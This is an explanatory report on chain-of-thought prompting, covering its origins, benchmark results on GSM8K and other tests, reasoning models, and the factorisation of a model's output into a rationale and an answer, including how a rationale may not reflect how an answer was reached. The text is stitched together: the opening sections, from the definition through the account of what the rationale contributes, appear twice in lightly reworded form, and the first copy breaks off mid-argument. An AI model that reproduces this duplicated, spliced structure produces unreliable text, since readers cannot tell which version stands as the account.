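# Chain-of-thought prompting and the factorisation of an answer into a rationale and a final answer

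## What is chain-of-thought prompting, and where did it come from?

Chain-of-thought prompting means prompting a language model to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. These steps are called a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or a rationale, among other names. The technique became widely known in 2022, when researchers at Google found that it more than tripled the share of school arithmetic problems that their largest model solved. Since late 2024, AI companies have trained models to reason this way, and many systems now produce a rationale without being asked.

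A rationale looks like a person working through a problem, and it may show how the model reached its answer. But the model generates the rationale by the same procedure as any other text, and nothing in that procedure requires the rationale to be a true report of how the model got there, even when the final answer is right. If q is the question, r the rationale and a the final answer, the model writes r with q as its input, then writes a with both q and r as its input.

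### Language models, decoding and prompts

A language model is a program that, given the beginning of a text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To generate a passage, software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Each token therefore becomes input for the tokens after it, which is how a rationale written before an answer can affect that answer.

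One way to pick the token is *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable one, so the same question always yields the same rationale and answer. Another is *sampling*, which draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the rationale differs on almost every run and the answer sometimes does too. If the model gives 0.6 to "9" and 0.3 to "27", greedy decoding always returns 9, while sampling returns 27 in about three runs out of ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the probable tokens, and at temperature zero it becomes greedy decoding. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used temperature 0 when their model had a single guess at each problem and 0.7 when it had a hundred, since at temperature 0 all hundred guesses would have been identical.

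A *prompt* is the text a model receives before it starts generating. It can contain only the question (*zero-shot* prompting), or it can put a few solved examples before the question (*few-shot* prompting), in which case a large model tends to follow the pattern of the examples. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers. Fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on examples, and it takes more computation.

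### The cafeteria problem

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrated the technique with an arithmetic problem: a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more, so how many does it have? The prompt put a solved example before this question, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. When the example gave only Roger's total, 11, the model also gave only a number, 27. No sum or difference of 23, 20 and 6 is 27, so the error can't be traced from the output. When the example included the working (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model also showed its working, 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9.

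The question about the apples was the same both times. Only the example differed.

For their experiments, Wei and colleagues wrote eight solved examples with rationales by hand and used them for every set of arithmetic problems except one multiple-choice set, for which they took four examples from its training data. They tested five families of models without fine-tuning and used greedy decoding, though they noted that self-consistency, which takes the most frequent answer over many sampled rationales, does better. The hardest test was GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 maths word problems that Cobbe and colleagues had commissioned from human writers. Each problem takes two to eight steps, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all.

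Solve rates on GSM8K for the largest model in each family, in per cent, according to Wei and colleagues:

| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex (size not given) | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| UL2, 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |

Whether rationales helped depended heavily on the size of the model. They lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA from 3.2% to 1.6%, and that of a GPT-3 model with about 6.7 billion parameters from 4.0% to 2.4%, because the small models wrote fluent rationales that made no sense and led to wrong answers. The kind of problem also mattered. On single-step arithmetic problems, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without rationales. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-3 fell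 from 79.5% to 73.5% when it wrote a rationale first. The technique helped large models on problems with several steps, but it did not improve answers in general.

Chain-of-thought prompting was also more sensitive to who wrote the rationales than one would guess from the headline numbers. When two other members of the team wrote their own rationales for the same eight problems, LaMDA's score on GSM8K varied only between 14.3% and 17.6%. But on a toy task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, the score ranged from 99.6% with one person's rationales to 71.4% with another's. For reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers could not write rationales that worked at all, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

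### What the rationale contributes

Wei and colleagues tested three deflationary explanations for why the extra text helps. For each one, they replaced the rationale in the examples with something that should work equally well if the explanation were right. The numbers are for LaMDA on GSM8K, where accuracy was 6.5% when answering directly and 14.3% with a full rationale.

Three changes to the examples in the prompt tested possible explanations for the benefit. The first put only an equation before the answer, to test whether writing down the equation was enough, and the score was 5.4%. The second replaced the equation with a row of dots, one for each character, to test whether the benefit came from extra computation, since the model runs once for every token it produces. The score was 6.4%. The third put the reasoning after the answer, to test whether reasoning in the prompt merely helps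 the model recall relevant knowledge, in which case the order should not matter. The score was 6.1%.

I find the last of the three results the most informative, and it is also the simplest. When the reasoning came after the answer, and so could not influence it, the gain vanished. On a task that asks for the last letters of the words in a name, LaMDA solved 77.5% of problems with the reasoning first and none with the reasoning afterwards.

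## What is chain-of-thought prompting, and where did it come from?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. These steps are called a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or a rationale, among other names. The technique became widely known in 2022, when researchers at Google found that it more than tripled the share of school arithmetic problems that their largest model solved. Since late 2024, AI companies have trained models to write out such steps, and many systems now produce a rationale even when the prompt doesn't ask for one.

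Given a question q, the model generates a rationale r, and then generates a final answer a with both q and r as input. The rationale reads like a person working through a problem, but the model generates it by the same procedure as any other text. Even when the final answer is correct, the rationale may or may not describe how the model reached it, because nothing in that procedure requires it to.

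### Language models, decoding and prompts

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To generate a passage, software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model on the result. Each generated token therefore becomes input for the tokens after it, so a rationale written before an answer can affect that answer.

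*Greedy decoding* picks the most probable token every time, so the same question always gets the same rationale and answer. *Sampling* picks a token at random in proportion to its probability, so the rationale differs on almost every run, and sometimes the answer does too. If the model gives 0.6 to "9" and 0.3 to "27", greedy decoding always returns 9, while sampling returns 27 in about three runs out of ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the probable tokens, and at temperature zero it becomes greedy decoding. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used temperature 0 when their model had one guess at each problem and 0.7 when it had a hundred, because at temperature 0 all hundred guesses would have been the same.

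The *prompt* is the text a model receives before it starts generating. It can contain only the question (*zero-shot* prompting) or put a few solved examples before the question (*few-shot* prompting), in which case a large model tends to follow the pattern of the examples. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers. Changing those by further training on examples is called fine-tuning, a separate and more expensive process.

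### The cafeteria problem

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the technique with a word problem: a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more, so how many does it have? The prompt put a solved example before this question, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. When the example gave only Roger's total, 11, the model also gave only a number, 27. No sum or difference of 23, 20 and 6 equals 27, so the output doesn't show what went wrong. When the example included the working (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model also worked through the apples (23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9) and gave the correct answer, 9.

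The question about the apples was the same both times. Only the example differed.

For their experiments, Wei and colleagues wrote eight solved examples by hand, each with a rationale, and used the same eight for every set of arithmetic problems except a multiple-choice set, for which they took four examples from its training data. They tested five families of models without fine-tuning and used greedy decoding, though they noted that self-consistency, which takes the most frequent answer over many sampled rationales, does better. The hardest test was GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 word problems that Cobbe and colleagues had commissioned from human writers. Each problem takes two to eight steps, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all.

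Solve rates on GSM8K for the largest model in each family, in per cent, according to Wei and colleagues:

| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| UL2, 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The effect of writing a rationale depended heavily on the size of the model, and also on the kind of problem. The 8-billion-parameter LaMDA did worse with rationales (1.6% against 3.2%), as did a GPT-3 model of about 6.7 billion parameters (2.4% against 4.0%). These small models wrote fluent rationales that made no sense, and their answers got worse. On single-step arithmetic problems, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without a rationale. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5%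 when it wrote a rationale first. The technique helped large models on problems with several steps, but it did not improve answers in general.

The method was also more sensitive to who wrote the rationales than a reader would guess from the headline numbers. When two other members of the team wrote their own rationales for the same eight problems, LaMDA's score on GSM8K varied only from 14.3% to 17.6%. But on a toy task of working out whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, the score ranged from 99.6% with one person's rationales to 71.4% with another's. For reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers could not write rationales that worked, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

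### What the rationale contributes

Wei and colleagues tested three mundane explanations for why the extra text helps. For each, they replaced the rationale in the examples with something that should work equally well if that explanation were right. The results are for LaMDA on GSM8K, where it scored 6.5% when answering directly and 14.3% with a full rationale.

Three variants of the prompt tested possible explanations for the benefit. The score was 5.4% when the examples contained only an equation before the answer, which tested whether the equation is enough without the surrounding prose. It was 6.4% when a row of dots replaced the rationale, which tested whether the benefit comes from extra computation, since the model runs once for every token it produces. It was 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer, which tested whether the reasoning merely activates relevant knowledge, in which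 case the order should not matter.

These results are not equally strong evidence. The equation did help on easier problems. On a set called ASDiv, it raised LaMDA's accuracy from 40.1% to 45.9%, nearly as much as a full rationale did (46.6%). The dots are weak evidence about computation in general, because nobody had trained the model to use them and there were only as many dots as characters in the equation. Moving the reasoning after the answer is the cleanest test, because text that comes after the answer cannot influence it. The gain vanished in that test. On a task that asks for the last letters of the words in a name, LaMDA solved 77.5% of problems with the reasoning first and none with the reasoning afterwards. A rationale therefore has to come before the answer to help, but an average over many problems does not show whether a particular answer came from the rationale above it.

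Wei and colleagues also read LaMDA's rationales for 50 GSM8K problems it had answered correctly, and found nearly all of them sound. They report two answers that were right by luck in the main text but only one in the appendix. In the appendix example, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go into a cave. The model calculated 12 for each group, then gave 12 as the number left without subtracting anything. Of 50 wrong answers, a little under half had rationales that were almost right, with an arithmetic error, a misplaced number or a missing step.

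The good reasoning found before right answers is less reassuring than it sounds. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* points out that it is hard to get the right number by accident when any number is possible, and much easier when the choice is between yes and no. Checking the reasoning also shows only that r is a good argument for a, and the model may have reached a some other way. The paper says that the rationale suggests how the model *might* have arrived at its answer, but that "fully characterizing a model's computations that support an answer remains an open question".

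### Rationales before 2022

Researchers had been training models to write rationales for five years before they found, in 2022, that a prompt was enough. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) assembled about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a worked solution in ordinary language. Their model wrote a rationale, then a special marker for its end, then the letter of one option. It chose correctly 36.4% of the time. The models they compared it with scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options.

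The score was modest, but they also made a lasting argument. Most earlier systems that gave explanations had answered first and then generated a plausible description of the decision. Ling and his co-workers held that a rationale which comes first, and gives rise to the answer, is a more faithful record of the steps. But putting the rationale first does not guarantee this, because their model still had the question as input when it picked the option, so the choice could depend on something in q that is missing from r.

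Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) compared the two orders directly in *e-SNLI*, on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. A system that chose the label first and then explained it got 83.96% of labels right, but only 34.68% of its explanations were correct in a sample they read from the correctly labelled cases. They then had one network write an explanation and a separate network choose the label from that explanation alone. Label accuracy fell to 81.71%, while the share of correct explanations rose to 64.27%. The comparison is not quite fair to the label-first system, which they had tuned only for label accuracy. It also lacked the explain-first system's attention mechanism, a component for looking back at individual words. Without attention, the explain-first system's share of correct explanations was 49.8%.

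Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, called explaining before predicting "reasoning" and explaining afterwards "rationalization". In this report, a rationale is an explanation written before the answer. In their reasoning setup, one model wrote an explanation from the question and its options, and another read the question and explanation and chose an answer. This raised the best accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 54.8% to 64.7%. Explaining afterwards also beat the previous best, by about 6 points.

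Work on arithmetic and computer code had a different motive. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation before each token, however hard the problem. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) let the model write its working in a scratchpad, a passage between two tags that comes before the answer. To add 29 and 57, the model would write the sum of each column and the carry, close the scratchpad, and write 86. On evaluating polynomials, the scratchpad raised the accuracy of a large model with four solved examples in its prompt from 8.8% to 20.1%, and that of a smaller fine-tuned model from 31.8% to 50.7%. The four-example condition is what was later called chain-of-thought prompting. Scratchpads did not always help. After fine-tuning on only 374 real programming tasks, the model predicted programs' output correctly 5% of the time with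 a scratchpad and 10% without.

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still treats scratchpads and chains of thought as separate techniques because a scratchpad stores results for later steps to reuse. The difference hardly matters for the relation between q, r and a, since both are text that the model generates after the question and then uses as input when generating the answer. Such text improved accuracy on GSM8K, where Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems after fine-tuning on full solutions, but 5.2% after fine-tuning to give the answer directly.

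### One sentence and two prompts

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the solved examples and ran the model twice. The first prompt was the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model continued with a rationale. The second prompt combined the first prompt, the rationale and a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed with its final answer.

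Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight solved examples with rationales raised it further, to 93.0% and 48.7%, while eight examples without rationales gave only 33.8% and 15.6%. The wording of the added sentence mattered. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. On CommonsenseQA, "Let's think step by step" lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%, and solved examples with rationales had also lowered GPT-3's accuracy there.

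The two runs generate the rationale and the answer separately, whereas a single continuous output contains both. The first run produces the rationale r from the question q. The second produces the answer a from both q and r, because its prompt includes the whole of the first prompt. The model can therefore use the question directly when it answers, as well as the rationale.

The final answer also depends partly on how it is extracted from the model's output. Kojima and colleagues needed a program, called a parser, to do this. For arithmetic, it took the first number, so "probably 375 and 376" became 375. For multiple-choice questions, it took the first capital letter, so a reply that named B, C and D counted as B. When the prompt includes solved examples, the usual method is to end each one with "The answer is" and search the output for those words.

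### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is trained to write a long rationale before it answers, even when the user doesn't ask for one. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own in January 2025 and described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

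DeepSeek began with an experimental version, R1-Zero. It put every training question in a fixed template describing an assistant that first thinks and then answers, with each part between its own pair of tags. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the tags. Neither depended on the content of the reasoning. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students that is far harder than GSM8K, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while the rationales grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The template is still a kind of prompt, but the developer wrote it, and the user supplies only q.

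R1-Zero's rationales were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added training examples with a more conversational style of thinking, and a reward for keeping to one language. The reward made performance slightly worse, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result, so some features of R1's rationales are there for the reader's benefit.

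Tags now separate the rationale from the answer, as "The answer is" did in 2022 and the end-of-rationale marker did in 2017. Everything after the closing tag is a, so the end of the rationale is unambiguous. In R1, a is no longer a single number but a summary for the user, which can contain reasoning of its own.

OpenAI described GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as its last model without a chain of thought. By 2026 some systems could produce several rationales for one answer. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that January, can divide a task among up to a hundred copies of itself working in parallel, each of which may produce its own rationale.

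## What does the factorisation say?

Once a tag or a closing phrase marks the end of the rationale, a model's output falls into two pieces, r and a. One formula relates their probabilities:

p(r, a | q) = p(r | q) · p(a | q, r)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability that the model, given the question, writes this particular rationale and then this particular answer. The right side is the probability that it writes the rationale given the question, multiplied by the probability that it then writes the answer given both the question and the rationale. This factorisation follows from the way language models generate text and needs no assumption about reasoning.

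### From tokens to two factors

A model that writes n tokens picks t₁ with probability p(t₁ | q), then t₂ with probability p(t₂ | q, t₁), and so on, each time with everything before as input. The probability of the whole output is the product of these n numbers:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | q) = p(t₁ | q) · p(t₂ | q, t₁) · … · p(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

This factorisation is the chain rule of probability. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) derives it for language models from the definition of conditional probability. The probability that a text begins with two given tokens is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, and each further token adds another factor. The rule holds for any random variables, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) stresses that they need not be independent.

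If we split the output after token m, the tokens up to the split are the rationale r and the rest are the answer a. The first m token probabilities multiply to p(r | q) and the remaining ones to p(a | q, r), so p(r, a | q) = p(r | q) × p(a | q, r). For example, if the token probabilities in a rationale multiply to 0.30 and the model then gives the answer "9" a probability of 0.98, the pair has probability 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.294.

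The end marker has to count as part of r. Without it, p(r | q) would be the probability that the output *begins* with r. The probability of "23 − 20 = 3" would then include the probability of every longer text that starts the same way, so the probabilities of the possible rationales could add up to more than one. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines p(r | q) as the probability that the model, given the question and an opening tag, writes r and then the closing tag. The answer has its own end marker.

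Ordinary sampling at temperature 1 therefore produces a pair (r, a) with probability exactly p(r, a | q). Other temperatures change the token probabilities, so they sample from a different joint distribution, which has its own factorisation.

This account assumes left-to-right generation, which most but not all language models use. A diffusion language model starts with blank positions and fills them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) gave such models 280 blank positions for reasoning and one for the answer, recorded when the model settled each position, and compared this with runs that kept the answer blank until step 140. Without this delay, a diffusion model may settle the answer before the reasoning that comes before it in the text. The factorisation still holds for the finished text, but its two factors no longer correspond to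 two stages of generation.

### Where r stops and a starts

The derivation works for a cut after any token, so the boundary between r and a is a choice. For its open gpt-oss models, OpenAI defined an "analysis" channel for the rationale and a "final" channel for the answer, with special tokens at the boundary. In OpenAI's example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" The model's rationale restates the question, describes it as simple arithmetic and concludes that the model should answer. The sum appears only in the final answer, "2 + 2 = 4." When the user asks a follow-up question, OpenAI tells developers to delete the old rationale from the input and keep the old answer, unless the model was in the middle of using a tool. The next q therefore usually contains the previous a but not the previous r.

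When no marker separates the rationale from the final answer, a parser has to do it. If an output lacked the words "The answer is", the parser used by Kojima and colleagues searched backwards from the end for anything in the right format. In their two-run method, the closing phrase also affects the answer because the model conditions on it. Replacing their tailored phrase with a plain "The answer is" lowered accuracy on a set of date questions from 67.5% to 61.8%. They used greedy decoding, so the rationales were identical and only the last step differed.

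A parser also merges outputs. If it maps both "9" and "9 apples" to 9, then p(a | q, r) for the answer 9 is the total probability of every closing text that it maps to 9. Some outputs contain no answer. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system for judging statements about images. In one test, 16 of 500 outputs from an 8-billion-parameter model reached their length limit during the reasoning, before the word "Answer:" appeared. In such cases the probabilities of the possible answers add up to less than one, unless "no answer" counts as an answer.

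### Summing over rationales

The same answer can follow many different rationales. To find how probable it is regardless of the rationale, add up the joint probabilities:

p(a | q) = Σᵣ p(r | q) · p(a | q, r)

Summing over rationales gives the marginal answer distribution, which weights the answer probabilities under each rationale by how likely the model is to write that rationale. One can sample from this distribution by sampling a rationale and an answer as usual and ignoring the rationale.

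In *Language Model Cascades*, Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022) wrote down both formulas soon after chain-of-thought prompting appeared, calling the rationale a "thought". They also expressed the technique as a graphical model, a diagram with a node for each random quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity directly affects the probabilities of another. Arrows run from the question to the thought and the answer, and from the thought to the answer. Solved examples in the prompt are extra nodes whose values are already known. The same structure can be written as a three-line program that gets a question, samples a thought given the question, and samples an answer given both. Dohan and colleagues called such programs cascades and extended them with further steps, such as a verifier that judges the thought.

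With all three arrows present, the diagram fits every possible joint distribution over questions, rationales and answers. Deleting the arrow from question to answer would add the assumption that, given the rationale, the answer doesn't depend on the question. Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't make this assumption, because q stays in the input while the model writes a.

Nobody can compute the sum exactly for free text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible rationales of just 100 tokens, so in practice people estimate it, for example by sampling many answers and taking a vote. A toy case shows what the sum does. Suppose that a model could write only three rationales for the problem about the cafeteria's apples (23 apples, minus 20, plus 6), with these invented probabilities:

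| Rationale | Its probability | Chance of 9 after it | Chance of 27 after it | Rationale and 9 | Rationale and 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misreads 20 as 2, so 23 − 2 + 6 = 27 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0225 | 0.4275 |
| B: 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2940 | 0.0060 |
| C: 23 + 6 = 29, then 29 − 20 = 9 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.2250 | 0.0250 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.5415 | 0.4585 |

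Rationale A is the most likely of the three, and it nearly always leads to 27. Yet the marginal probability of 9 is 0.5415 and that of 27 is only 0.4585, because two different rationales lead to 9 and their probabilities add up. A program that always chose the most likely rationale and then its most likely answer would return 27 every time, while sampling would return 9 in just over half of runs. In about 2% of runs, sampling would produce rationale A followed by 9, a correct answer after reasoning that supports a different number.

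### Answering at once

Here p(a | q) means the marginal, but it could also be read as the direct answer distribution, which is the probability the model gives to each answer when it has to reply immediately. Zhou and colleagues write the marginal with a capital P, since the model only induces it, and reserve the ordinary symbol for the direct distribution, which they call the "non-thinking probability". The table above doesn't determine the direct distribution, so the same model might give 9 a probability of 0.10 or 0.90 if it had to answer without a rationale.

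One network can give two different answer distributions for the same question. A network computes only the probabilities of the next token after a given input text. The direct distribution comes from a prompt for an immediate answer. The marginal comes from running the network repeatedly on its own output and averaging over every rationale it could generate. Because the two start from different inputs, the laws of probability don't require them to agree. For them to agree, the network would have to produce the result of the whole sum over rationales within its first few tokens, and ordinary training doesn't require that.

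Hybrid reasoning models make this easy to see, because they can answer with or without a rationale. They use a single set of weights for both modes, as Liu and Honavar (2026) note in *Thinking Leakage*. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the switch is a piece of text. Developers can stop the model from thinking by starting its reply with an empty think block, an opening and a closing tag with nothing between them (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) found that the inputs for the two modes differed only in this empty block. Alibaba also trained the models to respond directly after the empty block, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026). Another method, which *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) uses as a baseline, fills the block with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking."

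Both tricks fix r by hand and then sample from p(a | q, r), so the direct distribution they give is a single term of the sum without its weight. The marginal also includes the empty rationale, but weights it by the probability that the model leaves the block empty when r is not fixed, which is presumably close to zero for a model trained to think.

A model's answer distributions with and without thinking can differ greatly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* that Qwen3-8B scored 63% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition with thinking and 24% without. When a model samples its answers, its expected score on a question is the probability it gives to the correct answer, so a difference in accuracy implies that the distributions differ.

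But the 24% doesn't really measure answering at once, because the replies without thinking still averaged about 4,000 tokens and contained words like "wait" as the model corrected itself. Wang and colleagues had another model classify replies from three sizes of Qwen3 on three tests, and it found reasoning in the visible text of 92–100% of the replies that followed an empty block. The block fixes r as empty, and the model then reasons inside a. Liu and Honavar induced this without any training by adding the average difference between the two modes to the network's activations at one layer. This closed roughly 70% of the accuracy gap in three models, and the replies filled with wording typical of the thinking mode.

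Older experiments give a cleaner comparison because they allowed no working in the answer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) reports that a version of Google's PaLM 2 solved 19.4% of GSM8K problems after tuning to give the answer directly, and 58.6% after tuning on rationales written by people.

### Any text can take the place of r

The derivation uses only the rationale's position, not its content, so the formula holds even if r is a soup recipe. Given the question, the probability of the recipe followed by the answer is the probability of the recipe times the probability of the answer given both the question and the recipe.

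If we replace A, B and C in the table with three lines of gibberish that have the same probabilities, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the model gives 9 a probability of 0.5415 after each of them, the marginal probability of 9 is still 0.5415, although the text no longer affects the answer. If we instead replace them with the words "blue", "green" and "red" and keep the original probabilities of 9 after each one, 0.05, 0.98 and 0.90, the text strongly affects the answer, but "green" still doesn't explain why there are 9 apples. The factorisation holds in all three cases, so it cannot express that r is the reason for a.

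The factorisation holds whether or not the rationale affects the answer. *CRAFT* (2026), which is about language models for mobile networks, gives the same formula and adds that a trace which comes first "can be causally upstream of the output label". That is possible, but it doesn't follow from the formula. *CRAFT* also keeps a rationale only if the correct label follows from the rationale and the question together. This is a weak filter, because a row of dots might also pass it on any question that the model can already answer.

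An experiment with an image generator shows that r acts as additional input to the network. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) replaced the generator's own reasoning with other texts and scored the images on a benchmark called WISE. The score was 0.88 with no reasoning and 1.27 with the model's own 131 words of reasoning. Filler of the same length, in plausible photographic language, scored 0.83, so length alone did not help. A single sentence from a separate small model that had no exposure to the generator scored 1.24, and the benchmark's own 37-word description scored 1.51, better than the model's reasoning. Useful information in the think block improved the images, whether or not the model had produced it by reasoning. The numbers may not carry over to arithmetic, because a is a picture here and not a short answer.

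### The opposite order

The chain rule works in any order. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) points out that K variables can be arranged in K! ways (1 × 2 × … × K), each of which gives a correct way to write their joint distribution. For a rationale and an answer there are two:

p(r | q) · p(a | q, r) = p(a | q) · p(r | q, a)

The last term is the posterior over rationales, which is how probable each rationale is once the answer is known. In the example, if the answer is 9, rationale A has a posterior probability of 0.0225 / 0.5415, or about 0.04, while B has 0.54 and C has 0.42. Multiplying the probability of 9 by B's posterior gives 0.5415 × 0.543 = 0.294, the joint probability of B and 9 in the table. The same joint distribution can be factorised in either order, so r coming first in the formula is not evidence that a depends on r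 rather than the reverse.

Prompting a model to answer first and explain afterwards is a new procedure, not a new way of writing the old one. The model draws a from its direct distribution, then writes an explanation with a in its input. To reproduce the joint distribution in the table, it would have to give 9 a probability of 0.5415 straight away and then write A, B and C in the proportions 0.04, 0.54 and 0.42, but training doesn't enforce either condition.

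Experiments confirm that models behave differently in the two orders. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) added a sentence to each question asking for either the correct option or the logic first, and got inconsistent responses. Newer models are also inconsistent, and reasoning first does not always give better results. In *HALDETECT*, putting the answer first reduced an error measure from 0.092 to 0.050 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.142 to 0.082 for a 3-billion one. Outputs without a readable answer do not explain this, since excluding them barely changed the reasoning-first score in the test where the researchers could check. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) also found that the order can change the predictions of LLaVA, a model that takes images and text as input.

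Even two adjacent words can produce a mismatch. Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, hid two neighbouring words and computed their joint probability twice, once filling in the left word first and once the right. The two results differed systematically in 16 of 18 models on news articles and in all 18 on Wikipedia text. Part of the difference may come from the set-up, because models that normally write left to right had to follow an instruction to fill a gap.

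GPT-4 failed a similar test, on probabilities that it stated in words, in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). For example, it estimated the chance that the Republicans would win the 2024 US presidential election, the chance that they would win the popular vote, and the chance of each given the other. Multiplying the chance of either event by the chance of the other given that event should give the same number, the chance of both. At temperature 0, the two products differed by more than 0.04 in 58.8% of cases.

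Developers sometimes use the opposite order, showing a model the answer and asking for reasoning that leads to it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) measures how much the answer shapes such rationales, and treats the gap between p(r | q, a) and p(r | q) as a problem for training. Some gap is correct, since knowing that the answer is 9 should raise the probability of rationale B from 0.30 to 0.54. But p(r | q, a) can never exceed p(r | q) divided by p(a | q), so if the answer is reasonably likely, a rationale that the model would hardly ever write from the question alone should stay rare after the answer is known.

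### An answer fixed by the rationale's last words

Phan and colleagues put the cut between r and a in a different place. They made the answer a fixed function of the rationale: if r ends with "The answer is (a)", then the answer is (a) with probability 1, and every other answer has probability 0. They write this function as c, so that p(a | q, r) = c(r, a), which is always 0 or 1. Their reason is that a good rationale should leave no doubt about the answer. The marginal then becomes

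p(a | q) = Σᵣ p(r | q) · c(r, a)

which is the total probability of all the rationales that end in a. This simplified their training method, which then only had to adjust p(r | q).

The model is no more certain of its answer than before. Call the working s and the closing sentence e. If the cut comes between them, e is the answer, and the model's uncertainty about it sits in p(e | q, s). Phan and colleagues put the cut after e, so the rationale is now s and e together, and its probability is

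p(r | q) = p(s | q) · p(e | q, s)

p(r | q) now includes all the uncertainty about the answer, and any influence the question has on the answer other than through the working. In the apples example, the three rationales become six, such as A ending in 9 and A ending in 27. Their probabilities are the six products in the table's last two columns, and the total probability of 9 is still 0.5415. Given any one of the six, the answer is certain and the question has no further effect on it, but only because the rationale contains the answer.

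So p(a | q, r) = 1 does not show that the working produced the answer. Phan and colleagues found an example when they trained a helper model to write rationales with the correct answer in its input. One problem asks how much profit Josh makes on a house that he buys for $80,000 and repairs for $50,000, which raises its value by 150%. The helper's working arrived at −10,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 70,000. The function c uses only the last line, so it assigns 70,000 a probability of 1. In one run, the helper's rationales differed from those of the ordinary model by an average of 0.61 nats (a unit for how much two distributions differ) before the final answer, and by about 42.5 nats in the answer itself. The helper wrote much the same working as the ordinary model and added the correct answer at the end, rather than reasoning backwards from it.

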